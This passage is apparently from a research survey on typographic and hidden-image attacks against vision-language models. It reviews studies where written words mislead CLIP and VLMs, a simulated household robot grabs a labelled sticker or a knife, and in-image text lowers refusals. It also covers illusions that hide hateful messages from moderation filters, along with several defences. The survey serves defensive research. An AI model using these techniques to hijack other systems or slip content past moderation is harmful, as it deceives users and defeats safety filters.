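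### Sticky notes and 99 models

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a written word changes a model's answer, which a few striking examples cannot show. It used photographs of objects beside handwritten notes with a misleading word on them. Nine people took the photographs, each with their own phone, handwriting and surroundings. Every scene also has a version without the word and one in which software added the word. Comparing the versions separates the effect of the word from that of an unusual object or poor lighting.

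The researchers tested 99 models, including encoders like CLIP, which chose the label closest to the image, and VLMs that answer in text, which were prompted to choose an answer. The misleading words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, but the loss ranged from 2.67 to 66.37 points, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model. Software-made text had much the same effect as real handwriting, which is useful because it is far easier to produce.

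Westerhoff and colleagues also found that VLMs inherit the weakness from their encoders, particularly the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, and that a larger language model can partly compensate. Smaller LLaVA models lost up to 50 points. This fits how LLaVA works. If the encoder's vectors contain strong evidence for "iPod" and weaker evidence for "apple", a capable language model may still correctly identify an apple and a note.

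Some newer models make few of these mistakes on the same photographs. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) reports that, despite the notes, GPT-4.1-mini answered 99.1% of the questions correctly and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 89.7%. So the 26-point average is a poor guide to how current models handle this kind of picture.

### A cat marked DOG

Newer models have failed on a simpler picture, so it is too early to call the problem solved. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote "DOG" across a line drawing of a cat and told seven models to name the animal they saw. Six of them, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered "dog" in all 50 trials. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, answered "dog" 38 times and "cat" 12 times. When the researchers gave the instruction in Chinese,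 all seven answered "dog" every time.

The answer was stable across the 50 trials, but they all used the same drawing, so they don't show how often the models would fail on other pictures. Zheng and colleagues point out that a line drawing contains little visual detail and that a more realistic cat might have changed some answers. A word written across a drawing can also be read as its caption, unlike a note beside an apple, which is plainly a separate object. When the same researchers partly swapped the labels on pictures of fruit, the effect was modest.

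They also prevented the models from reasoning in words before answering. A model that first described the picture might have mentioned both the cat and the word. The test shows what these models answer immediately, and a product that lets them reason could behave differently.

### Is this a local bias?

The word on a note is a local detail, so a model that answers "iPod" might simply be more sensitive to small, sharp details than to the larger things around them. The SCAM results cast some doubt on this, because larger notes misled models more than smaller ones did, the reverse of what this explanation predicts. However, larger notes are also easier to read.

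The Stroop task is a better test because the word and its colour occupy the same place. Teker and colleagues printed each of ten colour words in each of ten inks, which gave 90 images where the word and the ink conflicted. CLIP picked the best match from ten sentences naming the word, then from ten naming the ink colour. It identified the word in 88 of the 90 images (97.8%) and the ink in 18 (20.0%). Guessing would get about nine right. CLIP got both right on all ten images where the word and ink agreed.

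Other tests gave similar results. SigLIP-2, a newer encoder from Google, identified every conflicting word but only 5.6% of the ink colours. When Teker and colleagues varied the background, brightness and colour tones across about 23,000 images, CLIP identified 99.5% of the words and 15.9% of the ink colours.

A simple local bias predicts the opposite result. Any fragment of a letter shows the colour of the ink, while the word exists only in the arrangement of strokes. CLIP recognised the arrangement and missed a property that every part of it shared. (It did not have to read the whole word, since a single Y is enough to tell "yellow" from most of the other nine.)

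By contrast, when Teker and colleagues replaced the colour words with scrambled letters such as "GRIV", 77.8% of CLIP's answers matched the ink. In another 9.8% of cases, the nonsense word resembled the name of its ink colour, so the word and the ink agreed.

Text evidently doesn't need a meaning to override the ink, as long as it matches one of the available answers. In a further experiment, Teker and colleagues printed the meaningless word "zarp" in all ten inks and added it to the list of colours CLIP could choose from. CLIP chose "zarp" every time. "GRIV" was less harmful because no answer on the list contained it.

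Something similar seems to hold for VLMs that answer in text. Lu and colleagues took 1,810 pictures with misleading words and replaced the words with four kinds of text, either relevant or irrelevant to the question and either supported or unsupported by the picture. For a question about the colour of a cloth, for example, a colour name was relevant. Irrelevant words did little harm, whether or not the picture supported them. Accuracy was 10 to 12 points lower with relevant words that the picture did not support than with relevant words that it did. If any small piece of text could distract the models, all four kinds would have caused trouble.

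The text also has to be legible. As Teker and colleagues reduced the contrast between the letters and the background, CLIP's answers shifted from the word to the ink colour, and when the letters blended in completely, every answer followed the colour. Very large letters slightly weakened the word's effect, apparently because some ran off the edge of the image.

CLIP's training on captions may explain part of this, because captions often repeat a name printed in the picture but less often give the colour of the print. CLIP's vectors do represent words more distinctly than ink colours. Teker and colleagues estimated the pattern of numbers that each word and each ink colour adds to an image's vector. The word patterns were about twice as strong as the colour patterns, which were all rather alike. Replacing one word's pattern with another's always moved the vector closer to the new word's label,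 but the same swap for ink colours worked only 36.7% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their method may have captured the colours poorly, so the true difference could be smaller.

Words do not always override the picture in more realistic images. Teker and colleagues used an image generator to make signs and icons whose words and colours conflicted. CLIP favoured the word on a red "EXIT" sign but the colour on a green "STOP" sign. These are individual examples, but they suggest that the prominence of each cue matters. Conflicts between words and colours differ from those between shape and texture, where both cues belong to the depicted objects and neither spells out an answer.

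### The wording of the question and the size of the model

Rewording the question can improve accuracy a great deal. Qwen2-VL-7B named the correct ink colour in 31.1% of the conflicting images when Teker and colleagues told it to ignore the written word, but in 60.0% when they simply asked for the ink colour of the text. They suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn the model's attention to it. Across nine variants of the question, the model's accuracy ranged from 24%, when asked for "ink color only", to 97%, when asked for the colour of the letters in the picture.

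Teker and colleagues attribute the high scores to clear and specific wording, but the worst question was also quite specific. No obvious rule separates the good questions from the bad ones, so anyone relying on such a model would have to test the exact wording they plan to use. The 97% score suggests that the encoder had kept the colour even when other questions led to low scores.

*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* examines whether larger models handle conflicts better. It compares 47 VLMs on Stroop images, photographs with misleading words, and several other tasks. "Computation" here means a model's parameter count, not the length of its reasoning. On the simpler tasks, small models did much worse when the cues conflicted, while the largest did about equally well with and without a conflict.

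Harder tasks, which added a second conflict, gave a different result. Small models performed at chance whether or not the cues agreed. Larger models did better than chance when the cues agreed but worse than chance when they conflicted, which means the misleading cue drew them towards the wrong answer. Greater size therefore seems to help a model resolve one conflict, but it can also make it capable enough to be misled by a more complicated one. Large models also differ from small ones in their training data, so size may not be the whole explanation.

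In the same paper, models either read the word on a picture or name the object it shows. Thirty-five of the 47 models were better at reading, and across all 47 the averages were 82.0% for words and 72.1% for objects. On the Stroop images, however, 37 of 43 models were about equally good at reading the word and naming the colour. The strong preference for words that Teker and colleagues found in CLIP and most of their small, older VLMs therefore does not hold for VLMs generally, at least when the alternative is a colour. The comparison with objects is harder to interpret, because reading a clear word may be easier than recognising an object.

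### A household robot that picks up the sticker

Misleading text can change what a system does as well as how it describes a picture. Zheng and colleagues showed models four buttons with a written request to select B, but told them in the prompt to choose at random. Most models chose B in most trials. Researchers have also used text in images to make models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

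Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, studied the consequences for a household robot. In simulated homes, the robot had to find a requested object, carry it to another place and put it down. In each test, they placed one sticker printed with the object's name where the robot would probably encounter it before the real object.

The robot's standard software recognises objects with a detector that written words do not affect, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to the software. The original detector still drew a box around each object. CLIP compared the contents of the box with the name of the requested object, and the robot accepted a match if the similarity reached 0.28. Without stickers, real targets scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. A sticker bearing the target's name could score as highly as the target, so raising the threshold to reject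 stickers would also have made the robot miss real targets.

The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 tests (67.8%). In 37 of the 40, it took the sticker. In the other three, the sticker was partly hidden behind a knife. The visible part raised CLIP's score for the box around the knife, so the robot picked up the knife. These three cases are the most worrying because the robot mistook a dangerous object for one that someone had asked for.

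Once CLIP had mistaken the sticker for the target, the robot's software saved that label in a three-dimensional map of the home and did not check it again. In several tests, the robot explored for a few seconds after seeing the sticker, then went back to pick it up. A single error therefore determined what the robot did afterwards, whereas a typical chatbot error affects one answer.

It is uncertain how far the 67.8% applies elsewhere. Without a sticker, the robot could complete only 10 of the 1,199 available tasks, plus another 49 except for putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu used only these 59, since a failure on any other task might have had nothing to do with the sticker. This is a sensible way to isolate the sticker's effect, but it leaves only 5% of the tasks, presumably the easier ones. They describe the 67.8% as exact because they tested every suitable task, but for similar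 tasks, 40 failures in 59 would be consistent with a true rate from about 55% to 78%.

The robot completed a wrong delivery only seven times, because in the 49 tasks where it already failed at the last step, it still failed there after picking up the wrong thing. The simulation also did not model the physics of grasping, and a real robot might have been unable to pick up a flat sticker. Iranmanesh and Liu report no test with a blank sticker or one with an unrelated word, which would have ruled out other effects of adding an object near the robot's route.

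The largest limitation is that the researchers built the vulnerable part themselves. They justify this by noting that other robots use CLIP or similar encoders, and report fooling one existing navigation system that does. They also describe an earlier project, CHAI, whose signs misdirected real robotic vehicles in more than 87% of trials, though CHAI's researchers had optimised their wording and appearance. The danger is therefore plausible outside this simulation, but the experiment does not measure it for any household robot on sale.

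Iranmanesh and Liu propose three safeguards but did not test them. The robot could confirm an object from several angles before adding it to the map, treat anything with printed text as uncertain, or run CLIP again just before grasping. Running CLIP again might not help much, since the sticker was still in view when the robot picked it up and would probably have scored high again. Checking several angles would help mainly when the first view was misleading by chance. Treating objects with text as uncertain addresses the cause more directly, but many household objects have accurate labels, and when two bottles look similar, the label may be the best evidence of what is inside. CLIP could also score the image against both the target's name and a description such as "a sticker with writing on it", which might distinguish the sticker from the real object with little extra computation.

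### Replacing the misleading words

Removing all text from a picture would stop these attacks, but it would also stop a VLM from reading signs and documents. Lu and colleagues designed their defence, QuISE, to change only text that might affect the answer and to work without access to the model's internals.

They first compared two ways of altering the misleading words in 600 pictures. Changing how the words looked, such as by blurring or slightly rotating them, raised two VLMs' average accuracy from 57.08% to 64.64%. Changing or removing the words' meaning raised it to 86.57%, close to the 88.92% the models scored on the original pictures. The appearance changes were mild and usually left the text readable, so the comparison does not prove that appearance is unimportant. Heavier blurring would presumably have raised accuracy more, but also removed other detail.

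QuISE has the VLM read the text in a picture and pick out any that could influence its answer, while separate software locates that text. It then makes two copies of the picture and replaces the selected text with a different irrelevant word in each. If the VLM gives the same valid answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer to the original picture. If the picture shows a mislabelled apple, the VLM should answer "apple" for both copies. If the question is about what a street sign says, the VLM should give different answers for the two copies or none, so QuISE should keep the original answer.

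Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on 8,558 pictures with misleading text. The table shows accuracy on the SCAM photographs, on pictures for which a VLM wrote the misleading text, and on the full set, which also includes text designed to blend into the scene.

| Model | SCAM photographs: no defence, QuISE (%) | Text composed by a VLM: no defence, QuISE (%) | All pictures: no defence, QuISE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
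| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1, 99.7 | 54.8, 76.7 | 72.7, 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7, 98.6 | 17.1, 63.7 | 46.8, 78.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9, 98.7 | 11.3, 54.2 | 43.8, 73.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7, 95.6 | 4.5, 39.2 | 33.2, 63.4 |

The low scores in the middle column show that resistance to handwritten notes does not guarantee resistance to better-chosen words. They do not measure the effect of the words alone, because some of those pictures may have been difficult anyway. The share of text-caused errors corrected is a fairer measure. QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of these errors and made only 0.5% to 1.1% of correct answers wrong. Asking the model to inspect suspicious text before answering corrected only 18.8% to 29.2% of the errors and made up to 13.0% of correct answers wrong.

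The small harm rate covers only pictures with misleading text, so it leaves out the main drawback, which is that the model gets worse at reading genuine text. Qwen2.5-VL kept 80.49% of its usual score on questions that require reading such text. Losing a fifth of that score would be unacceptable for processing invoices, though perhaps tolerable for sorting photographs of objects. Some of the loss probably occurs when both altered copies lead the model to the same wrong guess, which then replaces a correct answer.

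Requiring two copies to agree is still much better than relying on one, which preserved only 40.46% of the reading score. Requiring three preserved 83.24%, with a small loss of protection. Deleting the selected text gave slightly higher accuracy against attacks than QuISE but preserved 37 to 42 points less of the reading score. QuISE had almost no effect on ordinary pictures of aircraft, food and other objects that the model could identify without reading. It needs several extra calls to the model for each picture with relevant text. Lu and colleagues tested it only on existing collections of misleading text, not against people who knew how it worked.

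### Weakening the parts of the encoder that read

Another defence works inside the vision encoder. Some of the encoder's parallel attention operations, called heads, concentrate on text. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) find these heads and weaken them without retraining the model.

They add text to the margins of 1,280 ordinary photographs, so they know which patches contain it. They then draw random directions in the space of vectors that a head produces and calculate how much each patch pushes the head's output in each direction. For patch j, this contribution is

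cⱼ = aⱼ (vⱼ − F), with F = Σ aₖvₖ.

Here aⱼ is the attention the head gives to the patch, vⱼ is how strongly the patch's vector points in the chosen direction, and F is the average of these strengths over all patches, weighted by attention. A patch therefore contributes a lot if the head attends to it and it points in that direction more strongly than the average. If T is the average positive contribution from patches with text and B the average from the rest, the head's focus on text is

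T / (T + B).

A head that treats both kinds of patch alike scores 0.5, and one that responds only to text scores 1. Liu and colleagues average this score over many random directions and select the heads that stand out from the others in their layer. Sampling random directions takes less computation than training a probe to find the directions that represent text, and the scores become stable with enough samples. The search takes less than a minute on one powerful processor.

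CLIP classifies an image from a single summary vector, so the researchers stop the selected heads from passing information from the patches into that vector. On a standard set of pictures with misleading text, this raised the average accuracy of five CLIP encoders from 55.1% to 71.7%. Dyslexify, an earlier method that also disables selected heads, reached 67.0% with the same small amount of data. On ordinary photographs, the average fell only from 81.5% to 81.0%, so the change is worthwhile for an encoder that only classifies objects.

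The gains in full VLMs were far smaller. Many of these models have no summary vector, so Liu and colleagues replaced the entire output of each selected head with zeros. Across seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, average accuracy on pictures with misleading text rose by between 0.01 and 1.73 points. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it rose from 70.11% to 71.69%. The paper's abstract describes these gains as substantial, which the figures do not support.

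If VLMs inherit the weakness from their encoders, as Westerhoff and colleagues found with LLaVA, weakening the encoder's ability to read text should have helped more. The method may have missed many relevant heads because it judged each one by its effect on the first patch's vector, which may not summarise the image in these models. Or the language model may still have received the word through other heads and used it to answer.

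A more effective version could also do more harm, because an encoder that doesn't receive the question cannot adjust to whether the user wants the name of the fruit or the text on the note. QuISE uses the question and still causes some loss in reading text the user wants, whereas disabling heads makes the same change for every question. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on clean pictures changed by between −0.3 and +0.6 points, but they report no separate score for reading text the user wants. The benchmark they used, RIO-Bench, could supply that score because it tests both ignoring text and reading it.

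## Repairs by image processing, retraining and different encoders

Defences against misleading notes keep a written word from determining the model's answer, whereas repairs for hidden words have to help the model notice a word it now misses. People can find a word hidden in a scene by squinting or stepping back. Software can imitate both before the model receives the picture, so image processing is the easiest repair to try.

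### Shrinking the picture

*SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested eleven VLMs, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on HC-Bench, a set of 112 pictures of ordinary scenes. Half the pictures hide a word and half hide an object, such as a face, an animal or a cathedral. When asked directly what was hidden, no model recognised more than 5.36% of the words or of the objects. Naming the right answer and asking whether the picture contained it raised the best score only to 10.71%.

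They then shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels. Every model recognised at least 91% of the words and 91% of the objects, and o4-mini recognised all of them. The effect is in the same direction as in DecoyBench, where models read the soft letters only in the 64-pixel copies.

The size of the gain is less certain. When a model failed the direct question, the researchers asked a second one that named the answer, and the scores for shrunken pictures combine the results of both questions. Every picture in HC-Bench hides something, so a model that tended to say yes to any small, blurry picture would have scored well.

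Shrinking the pictures worked much less well in two retests. For *ControlTrace*, Liu and colleagues gave 84 of the pictures to Qwen2.5-VL-7B without naming the answer and used software to check its replies for the specific word or object. The model recognised 3.6% of the full-size pictures. At the best width for each kind, it recognised 30.4% of the objects and 57.1% of the words. Chen and Soydaner used a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, and shrinking lowered its score from 17.0% to 2.7%. The models and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison with *SemVink*, but these results are a reason not to rely on shrinking to reach 91%.

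Li and colleagues argue that the original failure occurs because near-duplicate image vectors bury the hidden content. They found about 1,000 such vectors for a full-size picture and about 10 for a shrunken one. But a picture 1,024 pixels across has 64 times as many patches as one 128 pixels across, so the number of duplicates would fall steeply even if their share stayed the same. Peng and colleagues varied the blur and the number of vectors separately, and their results suggest that fine detail is the larger part of the problem.

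*SemVink* also describes attempts to imitate squinting by lowering the brightness and raising the contrast. The paper gives results for only one picture, on which nearly all the attempts failed. These adjustments don't blur fine detail the way a real squint does.

### What a blur removes

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. If σ is the width of the blur in pixels and f is the spatial frequency in cycles per pixel, the blur multiplies the contrast at that frequency by

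exp(−2π²σ²f²).

This factor is close to 1 for coarse patterns and close to 0 for fine ones. Suppose a picture shows a brick wall whose pattern repeats every 40 pixels. A blur with σ = 16 leaves only 4% of the bricks' contrast. A large hidden letter, with strokes and gaps 60 pixels wide, repeats every 120 pixels and keeps 70% of its contrast, so it stands out. A line of small hidden letters, with strokes and gaps 10 pixels wide, disappears with the bricks. A weaker blur would not help, because any blur removes a larger share of the contrast from the small letters than from the bricks.

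The best blur strength depends on what the picture hides, which nobody knows in advance. Liu and colleagues blurred pictures 512 pixels wide that hid faint shapes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named 2.3% of the shapes with a blur of σ = 4, 11.0% with 8, 15.0% with 16, 5.3% with 24 and 2.1% with 32. For words hidden at a range of strengths, accuracy was 59.8% with σ = 8 and 39.2% with σ = 16. For shapes hidden at the same range of strengths, those two blurs did equally well.

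Qu and colleagues followed the blur with histogram equalisation, which strengthens faint shading by spreading an image's brightness values evenly over the available range. This combination helped more than any other change they tried on the hateful pictures, including shrinking, edge detection and conversion to grey. It raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and the Q16 classifier's from 21% to 82%.

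These figures cover hateful pictures only, so they leave open whether the processing also made harmless pictures look suspicious. Chen and Soydaner found that it can. They applied simple filters without any training to a mix of hidden hate and hidden digits, and the best reached about 60% balanced accuracy. A filter with that score that caught 80% of the hateful pictures would also flag 60% of the harmless ones. (They used a different detector, so the figure does not apply to GPT-4o.)

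The combination can also make a model much worse at reading characters it could already read. When Tu and colleagues applied it to characters hidden in textures, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 0.6% to 42.6% on large characters but fell from 48.7% to 1.4% on small ones.

### Several strengths at once

Tu and colleagues propose giving the model the original picture together with three processed copies. Software makes each copy by removing all frequencies above a different cutoff, shrinking the result and placing it on a white background. To check whether all three copies were necessary, the researchers also gave Qwen3-VL-8B the original with one copy at a time. The table shows the percentage of hidden characters the model read.

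| Copies supplied with the original | Large characters (%) | Medium characters (%) | Small characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly processed | 76.1 | 65.4 | 47.0 |
| Moderately processed | 54.3 | 90.5 | 74.7 |
| Lightly processed | 15.1 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
| All three | 77.2 | 92.1 | 92.0 |

No single copy worked well for every size. When given all three, the model did at least as well on each size as it did with the best single copy for that size, so it could evidently pick out the useful one.

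Other models gained less. The full method raised scores on characters hidden in realistic scenes from 3.8% to 77.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 5.2% to 56.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 3.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.2 and from 3.5% to 41.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four remained well below people. An operator would have to repeat such measurements after every upgrade, because GPT-5.5 and its predecessors performed unevenly on animals drawn in symbols.

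The model still needs the original picture for its other tasks. On RealWorldQA, a set of ordinary questions about photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 70.0% normally, 71.0% with the original and the three copies, and 44.0% with the copies alone. On factual questions about pictures, its score fell from 47.5% to 5.0% when it saw only the copies. A platform therefore can't just blur every upload and discard the sharp version. Sending four images takes about three times as many input tokens, and it raised the time per picture from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds.

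### False reports on ordinary photographs

Liu and colleagues compared these methods with *ControlTrace*, a small trained network. The generators that make hidden-image illusions usually start from a plain pattern, such as a white cat on a black background, and build a scene around it. *ControlTrace* learns to reconstruct that pattern from the finished picture. A VLM then receives the reconstruction instead of the scene.

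The table gives results with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The seven-view method comes from Chen and Soydaner, and its views include edges, silhouettes and blurred versions. In this comparison, the model answered separately for each view and its most common answer was used. False reports were counted on 10,000 ordinary photographs, with a prompt that told the model a picture was hidden but allowed it to answer "none".

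| Method | Hidden shapes named (%) | Hidden words read (%) | False reports on photographs (%) | Time per picture (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No processing | 6.3 | 2.6 | – | 139 |
| Shrinking to 40 pixels | 19.4 | 53.6 | 10.5 | 84 |
| Original and three processed copies | 33.3 | 63.4 | 9.0 | 374 |
| Seven views and a vote | 19.4 | 23.0 | 1.5 | 1,126 |
| *ControlTrace* | 60.2 | 61.6 | 5.3 | 146 |

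Shrinking the image takes less time than no processing, because the model has fewer patches to handle. *ControlTrace* adds only about 7 milliseconds and is far better on shapes, though not on words.

The recognition scores and the false reports come from different prompts, so no method achieved both with the same prompt. The recognition prompts did not offer "none" as an answer. When the model could say "none", it named 36.3% of the faintest shapes with *ControlTrace*, 3.9% with the three processed copies and 0.7% after shrinking. A model that answers "none" more readily will make fewer false reports but miss more shapes.

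Part of the reading was also guesswork. When the researchers rearranged the letters of the hidden words into anagrams in the same font, accuracy after shrinking fell by 34.8 points, and accuracy with *ControlTrace* fell by 31.8. Rearranging the letters also changes the overall form, so guessing may not explain the whole fall, but a model can clearly use its vocabulary to fill in letters it has not recognized.

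The seven-view method did much better in Chen and Soydaner's own test on HC-Bench, where Qwen2-VL-2B scored 98.2%, but they counted a picture as correct if any of the seven answers was right. Their result shows that a useful view usually exists, but a deployed filter has no answer key and must choose among the seven answers. On the shapes in the table, the same scoring would have raised the method's score from 19.4% to 45.1%.

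### Training a classifier on hidden hate

Another approach is to change the model instead of the picture. Qu and colleagues trained CLIP to separate their hateful pictures from about as many harmless illusions, using four-fifths of the pictures for training and the rest for testing.

In the best version, CLIP compared each picture with two learned vectors, one for "hateful" and one for "harmless", and chose the closer one. Training only those two vectors gave an accuracy of 63.7%, and training all of CLIP along with them raised it to 93.8%. This is further evidence that the encoder is the weak point for this kind of picture, and it matches Hemmat and colleagues' finding that retraining all of CLIP made it much better at naming shapes hidden in scenes.

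The classifier caught 94.7% of the hateful pictures in the test (its recall), and 93.1% of the pictures it flagged were hateful (its precision). Half the test set was hateful, so these two figures determine how often it flagged a harmless picture:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.947 × 0.069 / 0.931 ≈ 7.0%.

A false-alarm rate of 7% would be a bigger problem on a real platform, where hateful illusions would be rare, than in a test where half the pictures are hateful. If one image in 1,000 were hateful, which is probably too high, 100,000 uploads would include 100 hateful images and 99,900 harmless ones. The classifier would catch about 95 of the hateful images and flag about 7,000 of the harmless ones, so only about 1.3% of its flags would be right.

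Moderators would have to look at 75 flagged images to find one hateful one, compared with 1,000 random uploads. The classifier could therefore be useful as a first stage, but it raises too many false alarms to remove images by itself. For half the flagged images to be hateful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 7% to about 0.1%.

The rate on ordinary photographs may be higher or lower than 7%. Every harmless picture in the test hid something, and a photograph that hides nothing could be easier to classify as harmless. But photographs also contain people, animals and clutter that were never labelled harmless in the classifier's training data. Liu and colleagues' results on other methods show that the choice of harmless pictures can change the rate considerably. With the three processed copies, Qwen2.5-VL-7B made false reports on 0.4% of generated scenes that hid nothing and on 9.0%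 of real photographs. After shrinking, the rates were 2.3% and 10.5%. One likely reason for the higher rates on photographs is that they contain real animals and objects, which a model looking for a hidden animal may name.

### Learning to choose between views

Chen and Soydaner also used their seven views in a trained system for moderation, which leaves CLIP itself unchanged. It holds a library of known hateful messages, each in plain form, and makes the same seven views of the uploaded picture and of every message. The match between the picture and message j is

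Sⱼ = τ Σₖ αₖ sⱼₖ.

Here sⱼₖ is the similarity between view k of the picture and view k of the message, αₖ is the weight the system gives to that view, and τ is a scaling factor. A small network sets the weights separately for each picture, and they add up to 1. The system relied mostly on the blurred view for hidden slurs and gave more weight to the silhouettes for clearly visible symbols. Another small network classifies the picture as hateful or not.

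The system reached 93.2% balanced accuracy, compared with 79.5% when the same training used only the original view. Giving all seven views equal weight reached 89.1%, so most of the gain came from having several views. Chen and Soydaner conclude that choosing the views for each picture is necessary, but doing so added about four points, which is not much more than the variation of about three points between training runs.

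This system would have the same problem with rare content. It flagged 9.4% of the pictures with hidden digits, so if one image in 1,000 were hateful, about 1% of its flags would be correct. A moderator can see which known message it matched and which view it relied on, and a platform can add a new symbol to the library without retraining. But the system has to encode seven versions of every upload, and the library doesn't help name a message that nobody has entered.

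### Does the training carry over?

A classifier could score 93.8% by learning the outlines of the messages in its training pictures. Qu and colleagues had only 62 hateful messages, each in up to 30 scenes, and they do not report keeping any message out of the training set. If they split the pictures at random, nearly every message in the test would also have appeared in training. They warn that the collection may be too small to train a classifier without overfitting. Chen and Soydaner split their data by message, which is a harder test, and performance still fell on unfamiliar families of symbols.

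The results for *ControlTrace* are more encouraging for content than for methods of production. Liu and colleagues trained it only on pictures that hid pictograms at the faintest of the three strengths. It still helped with hidden words and with stronger patterns, because it had learned to undo the hiding process more than to recognise particular shapes.

That is also its weakness. When the researchers tried it on pictures from five generator set-ups, one of them close to the training set-up, it beat the three processed copies on three and lost on two. On one of those two, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named 4.8% of the shapes with its help, 5.2% without it and 22.6% with the processed copies. Blurring relies only on the hidden pattern being coarser than the scene, so it works better on pictures from an unfamiliar source. Training on several generators might fix this, but would need new pairs of patterns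 and pictures for each.

### An adversary who adapts

People who hide slurs in landscapes are trying to get past filters, so they will adapt to a new one. The pictures in the main experiments by Li, Tu, Qu, Chen and their colleagues were all made without knowledge of the defence. Chen and Soydaner name adaptive evasion as a remaining risk. *ControlTrace* passed the milder test of ordinary changes to a file. Compression, noise and lower resolution changed its accuracy on faint shapes by at most two points.

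Liu and colleagues tested *ControlTrace* against an attacker with full knowledge of the network, who made small changes to the pixels to maximise the error in the reconstruction. Accuracy on the faintest shapes fell from 43.3% to 20.3%, and to 9.0% when the changes were twice as large. With the three processed copies, accuracy on the same altered pictures fell only from 15.3% to 11.0%. The changes were aimed at *ControlTrace*, however, so the smaller drop does not show that blurring resists attack. The researchers also did not check whether people could still read the message in the altered pictures, which they must be able to do for the attack to succeed.

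They acknowledge that they made such an attack easier by publishing the network's weights. Keeping the weights private would help only partly, because attackers can also test uploads against a live filter and see what gets through. Running *ControlTrace* and the processed copies side by side would force an attacker to defeat both, but it would also combine the false reports of both methods.

### Encoders that recognise arrangement

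Blurring works around an encoder that misses the hidden pattern, but a better encoder might not need it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* compares 86 vision models to find out which encoders use the arrangement of parts. It tests them on pairs of pictures in which the same sixteen square pieces are arranged into two different animals.

The Configural Shape Score is the percentage of pairs in which a model names both animals correctly. With nine animals to choose from, random guessing would score about 1.2% (1 in 81). Because both answers must be right, a model that named each picture correctly 60% of the time, independently, would score only 36%. Unlike the shape bias of the cue-conflict test, the score does not rise just because a model gets worse at recognising texture.

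| Encoder | What it learned from | Configural Shape Score (%) | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, base size | Images and captions | 77.8 | 75.0 |
| EVA-CLIP, giant size | Images and captions | 77.8 | – |
| DINOv2, base size | Images without labels | 61.1 | 84.1 |
| Vision Transformer, base size | ImageNet labels | 23.6 | 76.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7 | – |
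| BagNet-33 | ImageNet labels | 5.5 | 61.3 |

SigLIP and the Vision Transformer in the fourth row are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but SigLIP scores more than three times as high on the anagrams. The best encoders scored nearly as high as people. BagNet, whose units each process a region at most 33 pixels wide, is a useful control for one shortcut: a model might recognise an animal from the seams where two pieces meet. BagNet had access to the seams and still scored near chance.

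Caption training can succeed even if captions generally provide little training signal for structure. Captions name the animal in a picture, and an encoder has to use the arrangement of the parts when nothing else distinguishes a wolf from an elephant. Captions seldom mention the outline that a row of buildings happens to form. DINOv2 instead trains one network, which receives small crops of a picture, to match the output of another that receives most of it. This rewards relating parts to the whole.

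Retraining methods known to raise shape bias did so substantially but left the anagram score nearly unchanged. They include training on pictures with swapped textures, training against small adversarial changes, and silencing all but the most active units. Anyone choosing an encoder by its shape bias could therefore pick one that has only become less sensitive to texture.

### Long-range attention

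The same study examines how the high-scoring models achieve their scores. The researchers restricted one layer of DINOv2 at a time so that each patch could draw information only from patches one or two steps away. In the middle layers, this sharply reduced the anagram score. Blocking the near patches and allowing the distant ones hardly changed it. The low-scoring Vision Transformer depended less on distant patches, though its score also had less room to fall.

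Comparing the vectors layer by layer gave a similar result. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, two pictures had the most similar vectors if they shared pieces. By the last layers, the vectors were most similar if the pictures showed the same animal, and sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, sharing pieces mattered most in every layer.

How an encoder represents position also seems to matter. The Vision Transformer with a learned vector for each position scored 23.6%, while versions that represent the distance and direction between patches scored between 38.9% and 52.8%. These were ready-made models, so differences in training may also have contributed. But the result makes sense, because an arrangement is a set of relations between positions, and an encoder that receives those relations directly does not have to work them out.

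### Why a better encoder may not reveal hidden images

Using SigLIP or DINOv2 as a VLM's encoder may not be enough. LLaVA-OneVision-7B has a SigLIP encoder, but in Liu and colleagues' tests it named only 0.7% of the faintest hidden shapes. It named 90% of the same shapes when they were shown plainly, and 46.3% after *ControlTrace* had reconstructed them. The model could recognise the shapes but could not separate them from the scene.

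The anagrams don't test that separation, because each shows one animal on a grey background with no second picture. An encoder can be excellent at relating large pieces and still miss a soft pattern behind sharp detail. A high score also doesn't mean that an encoder won't be misled by written words, as SigLIP-2 showed when it failed to name ink colours that conflicted with the words.

Changing the encoder also takes the most work of these repairs, because the projection and language model were trained on one encoder's vectors and need retraining with the new one. Blurring needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with closed models. The Configural Shape Score uses a fixed set of pictures, so it doesn't measure how well an encoder would handle pictures chosen to defeat it.

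### Higher resolution, several scales and image tools

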